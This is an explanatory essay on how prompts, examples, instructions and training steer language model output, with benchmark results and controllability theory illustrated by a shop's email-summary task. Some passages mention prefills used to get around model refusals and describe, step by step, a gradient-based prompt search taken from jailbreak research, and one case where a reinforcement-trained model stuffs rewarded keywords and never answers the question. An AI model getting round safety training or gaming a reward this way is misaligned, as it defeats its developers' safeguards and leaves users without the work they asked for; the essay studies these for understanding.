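The same examples can work well or badly depending on their order. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small, 2.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 four sentences labeled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. Reordering the four sentences could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced this to the model's tendency to repeat the label that appeared most often in the examples and the label that came last. After three positive examples and then a negative one, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative". It was also more likely to answer with words that are common in ordinary text. On a test where both answers were right equally often, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

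The model also copied whole answers. On a test of factual knowledge with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, though only 24.7% should have. It copied the last two examples more than the first two. A model like this might list too many of the shop's customers for a discount, because Marek's record comes last.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The user first runs the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" 50% each, but in one case GPT-3 gave them 61.8% and 38.2%. For each real input, the software then divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input. If a new review gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "negative". The correction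 raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it vary less from prompt to prompt. But like a steering helper, it needs access to the model's probabilities.

Adding more examples is an unreliable fix, and it makes each call more expensive. Zhao and colleagues found that results still varied widely with 16 examples, and Min and colleagues found little further gain beyond eight.

### Whether instructions and examples do the same thing inside the model

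If examples mostly point to a task the model knows, a written instruction for the same task should have a similar effect inside the network. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for this effect in attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. They converted each head's output into the words it most resembled. After "The antonym of push is", the output of some heads resembled "opposite" and "reverse", which name the task rather than the answer.

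In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of these task-naming heads were common to instructions and examples across 17 simple tasks. To check that the heads affected the output, the researchers recorded their average activity under a full prompt and copied it into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify the task. The model then began to name the capital, and the effect was similar for recordings from instructions and from examples.

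The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Earlier studies had found another kind of task representation, for which instructions and examples use mostly different heads. Instructions and examples therefore seem to share some mechanisms, to a degree that varies by task. All 17 tasks have simple names, such as "antonym" or "capital city", so a shop's house style, which has no such name, may work differently.

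The study also offers an explanation for some failures. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, and then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America", because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. Ambiguous examples like this one weakened the heads for "maker" and strengthened those for "country". The shop's prompt has a similar flaw, because its only damaged item leads to a replacement. A model could therefore link damage with replacement and send Dana another blender. The shop could change the example or define "request" in an instruction.

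### Closer adherence and less variety

An example can also make a model follow a written instruction more closely. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) asked 36 models to write a sentence containing four given words in a given order. The task, Ordered CommonGen, uses all 24 orders of each set of words. Llama 3.1 405B did best, including all the words in the right order 74.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4o.

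The researchers then added one example, "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." This pattern works for any four words in any order, so a model that copied it every time would get a perfect score. The 405B model's score rose to 87.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 66.8% to 75.8%. GPT-4o gained less than three points, and most of the other models got worse. Mistral 7B's score fell from 40.7% to 22.1%. Sakai and colleagues often saw models write a natural sentence with the words in a more usual order instead of copying the pattern.

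In every model, the sentences for different orders of the same words became more alike. The share of unique sentences fell sharply in some models, from 76.5% to 48.6% in Mistral Large, but rose by about a point in the two Llama models that had adopted the trick, because they wrote a new sentence for each new order. This sameness is useful for the shop's records, but a company that wanted fifty different product descriptions would have reason to avoid prompting with a single example.

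### Examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, raised new doubts about putting examples in prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". The paper advised users to describe the problem and the output format instead, but gave no figures with this advice.

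Two later groups tested the claim on mathematics and got opposite results. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples usually helped smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, five examples raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-weight model from 10.0% to 43.3%. The starting score looks suspiciously low, since an 8-billion-weight model in the same experiment scored 36.7% without examples. Five examples lowered the 8-billion-weight model's score to 23.3%. The larger model wrote interruptions such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem without examples, and fewer than three times with them. The examples may simply have stopped it from repeating itself without making progress.

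Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five reasoning models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. A single example cut accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16%, and three examples lowered it further. The models tended to copy steps from a problem that looked similar but needed a different method. Accuracy improved when the model first wrote down how the two problems differed and which techniques carried over, then solved the new one without seeing the sample solution. With this procedure GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, went from 34% without examples to 48%.

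Some of the benefit once credited to worked examples came from the format they taught. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, noticed that common scoring software for a set of school arithmetic problems took the last number in each reply as the answer. Models without examples put the answer in a box, as the prompt asked, and often lost the point because the software did not read the box. Examples taught the models to end their replies in the format the software could score. Even examples with everything blanked out except "So the answer is" improved the scores. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, recent models such as Qwen2.5 did as well or better without examples, while older and weaker ones still benefited from them.

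Results from two 2026 papers fit this account. In *Absurd World*, a test of reasoning in altered versions of the real world, examples lowered the accuracy of nearly every model, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 100% to between 88% and 98%. In *DeepSEA*, a test in Southeast Asian languages, three examples hurt performance in mathematics and science but helped most models with question answering and summarization. The likely reason is that the examples gave answers without working, and the models copied that format too, skipping the reasoning they would otherwise have done.

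Dana's email requires little reasoning, so sample records are more likely to help than to harm. If the shop also wanted a partial refund calculated, samples that showed only the final amount could make the model less likely to work through the sum first.

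## From 2022: instructions as the usual way to state a requirement

GPT-3 could copy the form of sample records, but it often treated a plain request as text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared it with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to do what the prompt asks. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

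The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each reply a score.
3. Reinforcement learning changed the first model's weights so that its replies earned higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

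The reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers the first reply as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. The chance is 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. That prompt had won a contest between two of the researchers, who each spent an hour writing prompts. The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. The new models also kept to explicit limits more often, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. They did less well when a prompt had several requirements or asked for a summary in a set number of sentences, which is roughly what the shop wants for Dana's email.

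### Control moves into the vendor's training

With FUDGE or DExperts, the shop would have collected formal sentences and trained a helper on them. With an instruction-trained model, it needs no data and writes the instruction "one formal sentence". But the model's training, rather than the shop's sentences, now determines what "formal" means. For InstructGPT, that training relied on the judgments of 40 contractors, who followed OpenAI's written guidelines and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. InstructGPT also hedged too much on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because the guidelines told contractors to reward humility.

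A vendor can also change the effect of an instruction by releasing a new model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, has separate advice for most of the company's current models. It offers a long instruction against bullet points and bold type, but tells users of Claude Fable 5.1 to remove or shorten it, because that model already formats less and the instruction may suppress structure that the content needs. Wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", which people wrote to make older models comply, can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often. Developers who have tuned a prompt to one model therefore have to test it again on the next.

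For all its current models, Anthropic recommends asking for flowing paragraphs instead of forbidding markdown, the notation for headings and bold type. It also recommends giving the reason for a rule. If a prompt forbids ellipses and explains that a speech program will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce them, the model can apply that reason to cases the rule does not mention.

### System prompts and prefilled replies

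Most vendors let a developer put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. The shop would put its four fields and style rules there, and send each email as a separate message. Anthropic suggests giving the model a role in the system prompt, and reports that even one sentence makes a difference. Like any prompt, a system prompt cannot completely rule out a token.

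Prefilling gives the developer more control over how the reply begins. The developer writes the first words, and the model continues from there. If the shop starts the record with `{"order_number":`, the model cannot open with "Here is your record:", and the most likely next token is the beginning of Dana's order number. Prefilling doesn't give the same control over the end of the reply, and the model may still add a comment after the closing brace.

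Anthropic used to recommend prefilling for JSON and for skipping introductions, though it never worked with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it replies. Models from Claude 4.6 on no longer support prefilling and return an error if a request ends with a partly written reply. Earlier models still accept one, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of them that Anthropic's guide lists as current. Anthropic says its models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It suggests enforcing a schema or simply asking for the format instead, and using code to remove any introduction that still appears. Developers had also used prefills to get around refusals, which they can no longer do with the newer models.

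Other vendors still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a test feature that forces a reply to begin with a given text, and in reasoning mode the developer can also supply some of the reasoning. Huawei Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's models among others, documented a similar feature in August 2026. LiteLLM is a program that connects to many vendors. Its manual page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefills, but this is out of date for most of Anthropic's models. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can prefill freely, since they control all of its input.

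### Checking compliance with a program

Once instructions had become the usual way to control output, researchers needed a way to measure how well models followed them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built from requirements that a short program can check. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or a reply entirely in JSON.

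In one IFEval prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and adds "Use less than 487 words". The sample reply gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program counts the words and passes the reply. It would also pass a reply that named the wrong person, because IFEval measures compliance with instructions, not accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues scored each reply in two ways. The strict score checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. The loose score also checks copies of the reply with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. The reply passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes the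 check. The loose score therefore accepts good replies that open with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also accept a reply that is too long, because removing a line shortens it. The strict score is the relevant one for the shop, because its parser would reject the introduction.

Under strict scoring in late 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual requirements and met every requirement in 76.9% of the prompts. Under loose scoring, these figures rose to 85.4% and 79.3%. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, met every requirement in 43.1% of the prompts under strict scoring.

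### Requirements the models had not practiced

Within two years, models with as few as two billion weights were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Vendors had been training models on its 25 types of requirement, often with artificial data, so a high score could be the result of training for the test. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new types of requirement for a test called IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every Nth word in French. They added these to 300 real user prompts that had never been public. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%.

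Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap as overfitting, in which the models learned the old requirements and not the general skill. The gap alone isn't enough to show this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult requirements. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they trained an open model on more of IFEval's requirement types, its IFEval score rose, but its IFBench score changed much less. Training on the same types with different numbers (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20) also gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's range.

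The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded each requirement the model met. One version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, went from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, but its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, the model had to say how far a flower shop should cut its prices, using 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. It kept repeating the keywords in bold and never dealt with the prices. Adding a reward for answering the question raised helpfulness to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30%.

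By November 2026 the best scores were much higher. *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, put Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Some of this gain must be real, but the 58 instruction types and the code that checks them have been public since July 2025, so vendors have had as much opportunity to practice on IFBench as they once had on IFEval.

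### Many requirements at once

Suppose a model meets each of ten requirements 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all ten in 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of replies, so almost one reply in five breaks at least one requirement. With 35 requirements, fewer than half of the replies would meet them all. To meet all ten requirements 98% of the time, the model would need to meet each one 99.8% of the time.

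Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured the decline by adding between one and ten compatible requirements to the same 216 writing tasks. In one comparison, checked by a program, 57.4% of replies met all five requirements and 21.3% met all ten. If the second five had been as easy as the first, and independent of them, the figure for ten would have been 0.574² = 33%. Each requirement therefore seems to have become harder to meet as the list grew. When GPT-4o judged the replies instead, it passed 81.5% and 65.7%, so relying on its judgments would have hidden most of the problem.

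*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 newer models on prompts with up to 12 requirements, drawn from 36 types. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters. When a prompt had one requirement, the models met it about 72% of the time on average, and each added requirement multiplied the success rate per requirement by 0.922. With eight requirements, the models met each one 40.7% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of replies. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in less than half of its replies when there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

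Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, but full compliance was more than seventy times as common as multiplying the averages predicts (40.7% to the eighth power is less than 0.1%). Much of the difference probably comes from mixing strong and weak models. If one model meets each of eight requirements 98% of the time and another never does, the average is 49%, and 0.49⁸ is 0.3%. But 85% of the first model's replies are fully compliant and none of the second's are, so the average is about 43%. The shop should therefore multiply rates for its own model and its own kind of email, though mixing easy and difficult emails can still distort the result in the same way.

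Independence is also a poor assumption when several requirements depend on the same thing. In Vasileva's test, a reply with the wrong number of sentences failed every requirement that used the sentence count. A refusal or a reply that breaks off early may fail all the requirements together. Failures then cluster in fewer replies, so more replies comply fully than the multiplication predicts. When requirements compete, fewer do. If Dana's summary has to stay under 12 words and also mention the product, the fault, the earlier fault and the refund, meeting one rule makes it harder to meet the other. Vasileva found a negative correlation in only one of 601 pairs, but had excluded combinations that cannot be met together.

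The kind of requirement matters a lot. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. In May 2026, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models, and several reached 100%. Arize then tried longer lists. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000.

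So the same GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words but often failed to meet seven of Vasileva's requirements together. Part of the contrast comes from the measure, since a reply with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50, and Vasileva would count it as a failure. The tasks are also very different. The model can copy a required word from the prompt once, but it has to obey a ban on one letter or keep to an exact sentence count throughout the reply. In Vasileva's data, compliance with structural requirements fell twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary requirements with each addition. Arize's result is good evidence that a model can include a long list of names or terms, but much weaker evidence that it can follow 2,000 rules of conduct.

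In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to remove such differences by making every instruction the same kind. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. The model got 95% of replacements right with up to 37 or 38 rules, but could handle only about half as many at that accuracy when every word in the text needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so the method is now more interesting than the numbers.

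Prompts in real software mix all these kinds of requirement. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working AI agents, with an average of 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. The best model it tested followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely, according to Kutomanov's review of earlier work. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting such a task into several smaller ones with shorter instructions. Vasileva found that planning before writing made no difference, and that letting the model correct itself or make five attempts helped it meet only one or two more requirements. The shop can do better by removing from the prompt any rules that code can enforce, such as the order of the fields or the format of a date.

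### Long conversations

The shop handles each email in a separate call, so its instructions are always close to the text they apply to. A chat assistant may have to follow a rule from 20 messages earlier. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test, MMMT-IF, in which models answered questions about images and had to follow rules about the form of their answers, which were added during the conversation and stayed in force. Averaged over three models, compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points, so much of the difficulty was in finding the rules again.

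The number of rules grew with the conversation in that test, but stayed fixed over 50 turns in SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov also reviews. Accuracy in SEQUOR still fell by more than 11% with a single rule, and by more than 38% with several. A language model judged the replies, so these figures are less certain than if a program had checked them. Anthropic suggests putting reminders into the user's messages in very long conversations, which fits the gain from repetition in MMMT-IF.

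Models can also perform worse when a user gives the requirements over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then keep relying on their wrong guesses. When a user has changed their mind several times, starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message may work better.

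### Changes of layout

Formatting changes that don't affect a prompt's meaning for a human reader can change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied details such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after field names in few-shot prompts. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats.

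Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested newer models with 12 prompt templates and found much smaller differences when a language model judged the answers. The usual scoring software had been rejecting correct answers in unexpected wording, much as it had with the boxed answers that Cheng and colleagues noticed in arithmetic tests. But a lenient judge may also hide real differences, as GPT-4o did for Harada and colleagues. Rigid scoring is realistic when the user's own software reads the output. If a new layout makes the model write "order no." instead of "order_number", the shop's database will reject the answer even though a judge might accept it.

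*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules, varying their format and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov reports that once a list reached 80 rules, almost every reply from all five models broke at least one, regardless of format or placement. Placement mattered at least as much as format, but the better placement differed from model to model.

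Rewording can matter as well. Kutomanov cites a study by Dong and colleagues that gave models several close variants of each IFEval task, some paraphrased and some with a distracting addition, and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded on every variant. GPT-5, the most consistent model, scored 18.3% lower than on the ordinary test, and the largest drop was 61.8%. Scores inevitably fall when a model has to succeed several times instead of once, so these figures overstate the effect of wording. Still, if the shop tests only one version of its prompt, it cannot tell how much of its compliance rate depends on that wording.

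## From 2023: which outputs a prompt can reach

If the shop's prompt fails to produce a formal summary, the wording may be poor, or the model may be unable to write such a summary in reply to any prompt. Tests like IFEval measure how often instructions work, but they cannot separate these two causes. Knowing the cause would help the shop decide whether to try new wording, which is easy, or switch to a different model or another means of control.

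In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) split the shortfall into two parts. Suppose people rate summaries out of 10. The ideal summary gets 10, the best one the model could ever write gets 9, and the one the shop's prompt produces gets 6. The point between 10 and 9 is the producibility gap, and the three points between 9 and 6 are the steerability gap. To measure steerability alone, the researchers asked people to make a model reproduce an output it had already generated.

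Most of the data come from image models. People had five attempts at each of 554 images, and other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A smaller study of language models had similar results. Several failed prompts in a row are therefore weak evidence that no prompt can produce the output.

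Control theory, which engineers use to design cruise controls and autopilots, treats whether any input can bring a system to a desired state as a separate question from how to find that input. Researchers can therefore use it to study which outputs a prompt can reach before studying how to word the prompt. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost surely. The definition includes "almost surely" because a model that samples could in principle write anything after any prompt.

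### The reachable set

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction to meaningful sentences, since real systems also have to deal with odd strings. They divide the model's input into the initial state, which is text the user cannot change, such as Dana's email, and the control input, which is text the user chooses. In their experiments, the control input comes first. An output is reachable if at least one control input makes the model write it next, and the reachable set contains all such outputs. They assume greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one result.

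A model would be fully controllable if it could reach every possible sequence of tokens from every initial state. Nobody can test that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a weaker property, k-ε controllability, which they can estimate from a sample:

P(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

Here x₀ is an initial state and y is a desired output, both drawn from a chosen dataset. The set Rᵏ(x₀) contains the outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach from x₀. If prompts of at most 10 tokens can reach the desired output in 97 of every 100 cases, then ε is 0.03 for k = 10. This value of ε applies only to that dataset.

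They also proved a limit on self-attention, the operation that attention heads perform. At each position, a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. Part of this average comes from the prompt and part from the fixed text. If the fixed text pulls the result away from the desired direction, the prompt has to cancel that sideways pull, and a short prompt may be too weak to do so. The desired result is out of reach if, at any position,

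s > k × γ, where γ = e^α × σ × M / g

Here s is the size of the sideways pull without a prompt. M is the greatest length of a prompt token's vector, and σ is the most the layer can stretch such a vector. e^α caps the raw attention weight that one prompt token can receive, and g is the total raw weight of the fixed text. If s is 1.5 and γ is 0.2, no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can succeed, because 7 × 0.2 is only 1.4. With eight tokens the limit rises to 1.6, and the result may or may not be reachable.

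The theorem can therefore show that an output is unreachable, but not that one is reachable. It also covers only one layer, while a real model has dozens, with other operations in between. And many different vectors can lead the model to choose the same token, so a prompt that cannot produce one exact vector may still produce the token. The shop could not use the formula to find out whether a prompt can produce a formal summary.

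### Searching for short prompts

Bhargava and colleagues tested whole models experimentally. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token. For prompts of up to three tokens, they tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that raised the target's probability most, and repeated the process to add another token in front. For longer prompts, they used a method that other researchers had developed to get around models' safety training. It starts with random tokens and uses gradients to list 128 promising replacements for each. It then tries 768 random swaps, keeps the best, and repeats this for 34 rounds.

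| Target token | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in the passage | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The percentages show how often the search succeeded. The true reachable sets may be larger, since a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. The first row is the least surprising, because the actual next token is often the one the model already ranks as most likely. For the random targets, prompts of four tokens or fewer could turn some of the least likely tokens into the most likely one, and a target's original rank did little to predict how long a prompt it needed. A model may therefore write a token under one prompt even if that token is unlikely under another.

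These prompts are often strings that no user would write, because the search picks tokens only for their effect on the target's probability. The results show that some input can produce the target, but not that a sensible request would. The search also needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients.

The task was also narrow, because each passage and target had its own prompt and the model had to produce only one token. The shop needs one prompt that works for every email and produces a whole summary, so a different string for each of 20 tokens would not help it.

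### Dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Apple, tested ordinary requests and let the user respond to the result. It treats a dialogue as a control process that starts from a context, such as a greeting. The user makes a request, the model replies, and a measuring program scores the reply. If the score is wrong, the user gives feedback and the model tries again. In one example, the user asks for a string of five characters and gets "A string", which has eight. After two corrections, the model produces "Cakes".

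The framework separates three properties that people easily confuse:

- A score is reachable from a context if some allowed request leads to it.
- A score is controllable if it is reachable from every context, or in a looser version, from at least a share 1 − α of them. (This α has nothing to do with steering strength.)
- The model is calibrated if the score matches the one requested.

A model that wrote casual text when asked for formal text, and formal text when asked for casual, could reach both styles from any context and still be badly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem in two image models. Both could produce every level of color saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was below 0.1.

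### How many dialogues a test needs

A formality score can take any value between 0 and 1, so the researchers allow a tolerance, which was 0.1 in their experiments, and divide the scale into bins of that width. They also ignore any bin that fewer than a share p of the random requests lead to. If each of N bins has a probability of at least p, the chance that m samples miss a particular bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance that they miss at least one is at most N times as large. Keeping that chance below δ_R requires

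m ≥ log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p)

and never fewer than N samples. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the formula gives log(0.0001) / log(0.95) = 179.6, so the test needs 180 samples for each context.

It then has to cover enough contexts. The software estimates the reachable set for each one and keeps only the scores that appear in all of them. With α = 0.1, a score that fewer than 90% of contexts can reach has a chance of less than 0.9ᶜ of surviving c contexts. The second theorem requires

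c ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated error from scores that survive wrongly, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it. With both at 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.9, or 57 contexts. The whole test then takes 57 × 180 = 10,260 generations, or more if each dialogue has several turns. The confidence in the result is 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90%. This is why δ_R has to be so small: with δ_R = 0.05, errors would pile up over the 57 contexts and leave a confidence of only about 5%.

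Cheng and colleagues used 61 contexts with 204 requests each, a total of 12,444 dialogues, to reach 95% confidence. The formulas assume nothing about the model, so they tend to require more samples than necessary. In a test on Gemma3-4B, the first formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough.

The method is also stricter than the definition of controllability. A score that 95% of contexts can reach meets the 90% standard, but it may have as little as a 5% chance of remaining in the estimate after all 57 contexts are checked. Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate never leaves out a controllable score, but this is true only of scores that every context can reach. A finding of "not fully controllable" is therefore weaker evidence than a finding of "controllable".

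Rare outcomes take many samples to find. To be 95% sure of seeing an invalid record that turns up once in a thousand replies, the shop would need 3,688 samples for a single context, using two bins (valid and invalid), p = 0.001 and δ_R = 0.05. It is safer to calculate the number afresh for each test than to rely on the paper's worked example with eight bins, which gives 2,204 samples where the formula gives 5,073 and seems to mix base-10 and natural logarithms.

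### Asking for a level of formality

The main text experiment used three small models trained to follow instructions: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the opening of each dialogue. The user then asked for a story with a random level of formality, such as 25.65%, and a neural network trained to judge formality scored the reply. If the score was off, the feedback gave the requested and actual levels. Dialogues could run for up to five turns.

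The request appeared either alone or after five examples, which ranged from "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100% to "hey man how's it goin" at 0%. Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable after five turns, though the range of controllable scores grew over those turns. All three tended to produce formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it.

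For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with five examples covered more of the range than five turns with feedback but no examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the five turns with feedback covered more.

The models used the feedback poorly. Their scores often overshot the target instead of moving steadily towards it, even though the feedback included how far off they were. This was most visible in the two models that did best with examples. In some dialogues, feedback had almost no effect. For example, when asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B wrote a long, stilted paragraph that scored 99.72%. After feedback that this was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then changed the last words to "immediately", then to "without delay", and finally back to "at once". All of these scored above 99.6%.

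In the sample dialogues, Qwen3-4B tended to pick the example closest to the requested formality and change a few words, which may be how the examples helped. Asked for 25.65% formality, it adapted the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", into "wow i'm so tired of this weather". This scored 12.27%, and a second attempt about being fed up with the rain scored 25.24%. Neither sentence tells much of a story, but the test measured only formality.

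### Size and other tasks

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test without examples on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Larger models could reach more of the formality range. They were also better calibrated, but most of that gain came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. At 14 billion, the average distance between requested and actual formality was still about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random output. The paper gives the number of turns as five in one place and one in another.

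A model that ignored the request and always wrote text with a formality of 0.5 would miss by 0.25 on average. The 14-billion-weight model responded to the request and could reach far more levels, but its typical error was no smaller. Qwen3-4B with five examples had a median error of 0.09, so for this task examples helped much more than a larger model did.

A model's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B was controllable over the whole range of formality but not on the choice between an odd and an even number, while Qwen3-4B was perfect on that choice. Asked for a sentence with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

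In the test with odd and even numbers, SmolLM3-3B was usually right but not controllable, because its success depended on how the conversation had opened. Similarly, a prompt for the shop's emails may work 98% of the time overall and still fail regularly on one kind of email, such as a complaint that quotes an earlier conversation.

### Beyond small models and one scorer

The guarantees hold only for the requests, contexts and scoring program that the researchers chose. Better wording might reach a level of formality that their one template could not, and they confirmed by hand that some prompt could produce text near both ends of the scale. The shop can therefore use *GenCtrl* to measure how well a particular way of asking works, with a known margin of error, but a failure may still be due to the wording. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly*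 also notes that the largest model tested had 14 billion weights and that the study left out the frontier models many people use every day.

The scorer is another weak point because it is a neural network that makes errors of its own, and the difference between 96% and 99.6% formality probably means nothing to a reader. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, avoided this problem by measuring text with fixed rules. Their formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech, and they also measured reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length. They asked models including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B to rewrite texts, for example to make a passage "slightly more formal".

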